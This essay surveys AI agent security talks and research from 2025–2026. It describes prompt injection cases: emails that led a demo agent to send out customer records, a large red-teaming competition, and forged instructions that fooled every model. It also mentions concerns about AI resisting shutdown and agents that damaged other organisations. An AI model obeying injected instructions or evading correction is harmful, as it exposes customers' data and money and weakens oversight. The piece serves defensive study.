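A chatbot that only answers questions can do limited damage. Someone who tricks it may get it to produce false or offensive text, or to reveal something from the documents it can search. An agent can also take actions. A company might let it read incoming email, look up customers and change their records, with permissions that an employee would otherwise hold.

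Language models are easy to trick because they receive their owner's instructions and the material they are working on as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish between them. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions in an email, web page or document that the AI will read. Agents are especially exposed because their tasks often involve reading text from strangers.

Researchers from the security company Zenity demonstrated such an attack at the main conference in 2025, according to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025). They built a customer-service agent modelled on one used by the consultancy McKinsey and connected it to a customer database. One of the researchers, Tamir Ishay Sharbat, then sent it a series of emails containing instructions. The agent described its data sources and tools and emailed him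 customer records, without any employee having to click on anything.

Sharbat said that designers often filter an agent's inputs and outputs, but not what passes between the model and its tools. Microsoft, whose software the team had used to build the agent, blocked the particular prompts. Sharbat's colleague Michael Bargury doubted that this solved the problem, since an attacker can ask for the same thing in different words.

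### Agents and interfaces at the 2025 summit

The AI Summit announced Protect AI's opening talk as "The New Frontier: AI Agents & Security Risks", but nobody appears to have published an account of it.

Chuck Herrin of F5 spoke about the application programming interfaces (APIs) that connect AI to other software. An API lets one program request data or actions from another, and each address that accepts such requests is an endpoint. Herrin said that companies with generative AI have at least five times more API endpoints, SiliconANGLE reported. He argued that companies were "blowing up" their attack surface and could not secure AI without securing their APIs.

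SiliconANGLE gave no source for the figure, and F5 sells protection for APIs. Companies that adopt AI early may also have had more software to begin with. But Herrin's basic point is sound, because every tool an agent uses is another connection that needs permission checks and monitoring. Sharbat got the customer records through such a connection. When asked, Herrin named "Trust it" as the one thing nobody should ever do in AI security.

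SiliconANGLE quoted only one of the three speakers on the AI myths panel, Apostol Vassilev of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). His quoted remarks probably came from that session.

Forrester reported that breakout sessions at the summit and elsewhere at Black Hat 2025 included warnings that AI would worsen the shortage of security skills. If companies use AI in place of junior employees, fewer people will gain the experience they need for senior jobs.

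### The "success rate of 100%"

Vassilev said that attacks on agents had "a success rate of 100%". SiliconANGLE quoted the remark just after describing a report by the security company Coalfire, but did not specify which test he meant. Two tests he may have meant had come out in the last days of July.

Coalfire's *100% Hacked* (2025) reports that the company broke into every generative and agentic AI application it had tested. Coalfire launched a set of paid AI security services in the same press release. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Zou and colleagues, describes a large public competition to attack agents.

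Vassilev probably meant the competition. That December, Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) cited Zou and colleagues for a "near perfect" success rate against agents. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, had also helped coordinate the judging. Its successor, CAISI, describes its own work with the competition's host, Gray Swan AI, in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. It is still uncertain that Vassilev meant the competition, because Coalfire had drawn on NIST's standards and Vassilev may have known Coalfire's report too.

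The competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 leading AI models, competing for $171,800 in prizes. The researchers wrote 44 scenarios, each with a job for the agent, simulated tools and a specific violation for the attacker to cause, such as disclosing another patient's medical records. Participants could write to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read. AI judges first decided whether an attack had worked, and human experts could review appeals.

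Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and about 62,000 (roughly 3.4 percent) succeeded. The success rate per user session was 12.7 percent. The 100 percent figure means that attackers eventually made every model commit every type of violation they tested on it.

These results are compatible because an attacker can keep trying. If each email had an independent 1 percent chance of fooling an agent, an attacker who sent 500 would have a 99 percent chance of fooling it at least once. Zou and colleagues found a similar effect when they selected 4,700 successful attacks and tested them on 19 models. A single try caused a violation 20 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the model, and ten tries raised the rate to nearly 100 percent for most models.

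Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for direct requests. The gap was widest when attackers wanted the agent to take a forbidden action, with success rates of 36.8 percent and 4.2 percent. This is a serious problem for companies because agents are most useful when they can read outside material and act on it.

The competition was harsher than many real settings because participants saw immediately whether an attack had worked and could keep trying for weeks, whereas a company might notice and block them. The models also dated from early 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition in which some models resisted every attempt at some of the 41 violations tested. The researchers still collected 2,679 successful attacks for a new benchmark.

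Security Magazine's *AI Applications Contain Security Vulnerabilities, According to Report* (2026) reported another 100 percent result, from the testing company BreachLock, which found vulnerabilities in every AI application it examined. This is a weaker result than a successful attack, because an application can contain a vulnerability without anyone having managed to steal data through it.

### Can filters ever be complete?

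Vassilev argues in his December paper that no set of filters can stop every harmful prompt. He adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. He treats a company's filters as a checker that verifies proofs of true statements. His theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement it cannot verify, whatever proof it is given.

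The proof does not fully support this, because the statement that the checker cannot verify is about how long a computer program must be to produce a particular prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A filter that refused every prompt would also stop every attack, but it would make the product unusable. The competition is better evidence that companies should expect their filters to fail. Vassilev still sees value in filters, and recommends that defenders keep looking for new attacks and updating their rules to block them.

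### Applying Vassilev's rule to a refund agent

At the summit, Vassilev advised companies to expose agents only to "assets and data you are willing to live without". Suppose a shop has an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. An attacker sends an email containing a forged notice from the shop's management, which tells the agent that the refund rules have changed. Zou and colleagues found that fake instructions like this could break every model in the competition.

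To apply the rule, the shop has to assume the attack works and ask what it would lose. The table gives an example with invented amounts.

| Access | Possible loss | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Money paid out on false claims | One refund per order, to the original card, up to $50 each and $1,000 a day |
| Customer records | Other customers' names, addresses and purchases | Only the orders of the customer who has logged in |
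| Company mailbox | Private messages, or fraudulent emails sent in the shop's name | Only the current message, with replies only to that customer's registered address |

The payment system and the database have to enforce these limits. If the shop only writes them into the agent's instructions, an attacker who can talk the agent into issuing a refund can also talk it into ignoring the limits.

With the daily cap in place, an attack that staff discover after a week costs the shop at most $7,000. If the shop can accept that loss, it can let the agent issue refunds. It should not give the agent access to the full customer database, because it cannot recover leaked records or limit the harm to the people in them.

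The rule makes the agent less useful, because staff must handle every refund above $50 and customers have to log in before the agent can help them. A company that followed the rule strictly would also keep agents away from its most valuable data, where they might save the most work. Many companies will accept more risk than Vassilev advised, but they can still use his question to decide which access to remove first.

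### Hamiel's case for ordinary security

Nathan Hamiel has argued that companies already know how to do much of this work. In The AI Summit's *Industry Veteran Nathan Hamiel Discusses AI Security Challenges and Opportunities* (2025), an interview before that year's summit, he said that "most of AI security is just application and product security". He explained that a model does nothing until someone builds it into an application, which is where the risks arise.

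Hamiel's first step is an inventory of the company's applications, since a security team cannot protect software it doesn't know about. This includes products the company bought for other reasons that have since had generative AI added by their makers. The second is a programme for checking the security of applications. He also warned that suppliers may store sensitive data in unexpected places or use it to train their models.

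His research with Nils Amiet supports the argument. They broke into AI tools for software developers, mostly without prompt injection. One tool, CodeRabbit, reviews code by running other programs on it. SC Media reported that some of these programs could load material from outside, which let the researchers steal secret keys. CodeRabbit's makers have since fixed the flaw. This type of mistake is old, but it can do more damage in AI tools because they often have wide access to a company's systems.

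Hamiel presented this research in the Briefings, although the interview describes it as the subject of his coming session at the summit. SC Media dates the talk to Thursday 7 August, two days after the summit. Hamiel (2025) released the slides that same day in *Hack To The Future Slides And Content*, describing them as slides from a Black Hat USA presentation. The interviewer also called him the summit's AI track lead, but he holds that role on the Briefings review board. His only confirmed appearance at the summit is on the myths panel.

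Established security methods can limit the damage from attacks on generative AI, but they do not cover every risk. Programmers stop attackers from slipping commands into a database by keeping commands and data separate, but language models offer no equally reliable separation. Hamiel acknowledged that security teams were not used to systems that someone could manipulate through conversation into doing things their developers never intended.

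Researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities later made this case in more detail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules in the software around it. The researchers examined eleven real attacks on agents and explained how established principles of computer security could have prevented them. They acknowledged that applying those principles to agents still required research.

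### The SPAR test

Hamiel uses four conditions to judge whether an AI product is safe to use, which he calls SPAR:

- **Security:** the product is secure against attack.
- **Privacy:** it respects the user's privacy.
- **Alignment:** it serves the user's best interests.
- **Reliability:** it works dependably.

A product has to meet all four requirements. The refund agent could resist every attack and still fail on reliability if it approved one claim and rejected an identical one. It could also fail on privacy if its supplier kept customers' emails to train a model.

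SPAR gives buyers a useful list of questions, but in the interview Hamiel did not set a pass mark for any of its four conditions. Alignment is particularly hard to judge when a product serves more than one person. For example, a shop may want its agent to refuse doubtful refunds while the customer wants the money, so whether the agent is aligned depends on which of them counts as the user.

### The 2026 agenda

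The AI Summit Series said its third edition would discuss how company use of AI was "accelerating faster than governance and security frameworks". Governance here means deciding who may use AI and for what purpose, and who is responsible when it goes wrong. The organizer also listed secure models and responsible AI strategies as subjects.

A survey published the week before the summit supports the organisers' claim. *15 AI Security Lessons From Black Hat and Ai4 2026* (Freestone, 2026) reports that Kiteworks, a data-security company, surveyed 459 managers in security, compliance and IT. The survey covered several ways to contain AI, including a kill switch and behaviour monitoring, and none was in place at more than 31 percent of organisations. Kiteworks gains from concern about this gap, and the figure is less alarming if many of the organisations had few agents to contain.

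Forrester (2026) sent analysts to the summit, but they reported nothing specific from it.

Speakers at the main conference addressed the same gap. According to Anscombe (2026), who writes for the security company ESET, David Weston of Microsoft said that agents log in, use tools and inherit permissions as employees do, but without the oversight that makes employees accountable. IANS reported that Fotis Chantzis, who leads agent security at OpenAI, proposed giving each agent its own identity and permissions that cover only its current task, and recording every tool and system it uses. The refund agent would then have its own account instead of borrowing an employee's, and investigators could see which orders it had opened.

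Records alone may not be enough. Forrester's analysts noted that OpenAI needed enormous quantities of logs to work out what its own agents had done, and that most companies lack the computing power to do the same. An agent can also cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless.

### Risk to the company and loss of control

In the recorded advice, risk mostly means loss to the company that uses AI: stolen data, fraudulent payments or a product that doesn't work. This suits an audience of security managers, who are employed to prevent such losses. The focus on the company also affects how speakers use "alignment". For Hamiel, an aligned product serves its user's interests. In his December paper, Vassilev defined alignment as accepting the prompts that the host organisation's policy allows and blocking the rest.

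Researchers who worry about very capable AI use the word more broadly. They ask whether a system's goals match what people want and, if not, whether people could still correct or stop it. They are concerned that an AI might pursue goals nobody gave it and resist being shut down. Such a system could be dangerous without an outside attacker, even if it had followed company policy in every test.

In his comments on the 2026 conference, Anscombe wrote that AI is within human control, and that if a system is not under control, the simple solution is to switch it off and restart it with proper safeguards. People who worry about loss of control doubt that this will always be possible with a more capable system.

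No recorded session at the summit addressed loss of control. The closest discussion was at the main conference in 2026, where OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in. The lack of a record is only weak evidence that the summit didn't cover the subject, because the press quoted little from the last two editions. A session on "agentic AI risks" could easily have included it.

Narrow permissions restrict an agent whether an attacker has tricked it or it is pursuing a goal of its own. But a company following Vassilev's rule considers only the losses it could tolerate itself. OpenAI's models damaged the security of other organisations, which had no say in how much access OpenAI gave the models.
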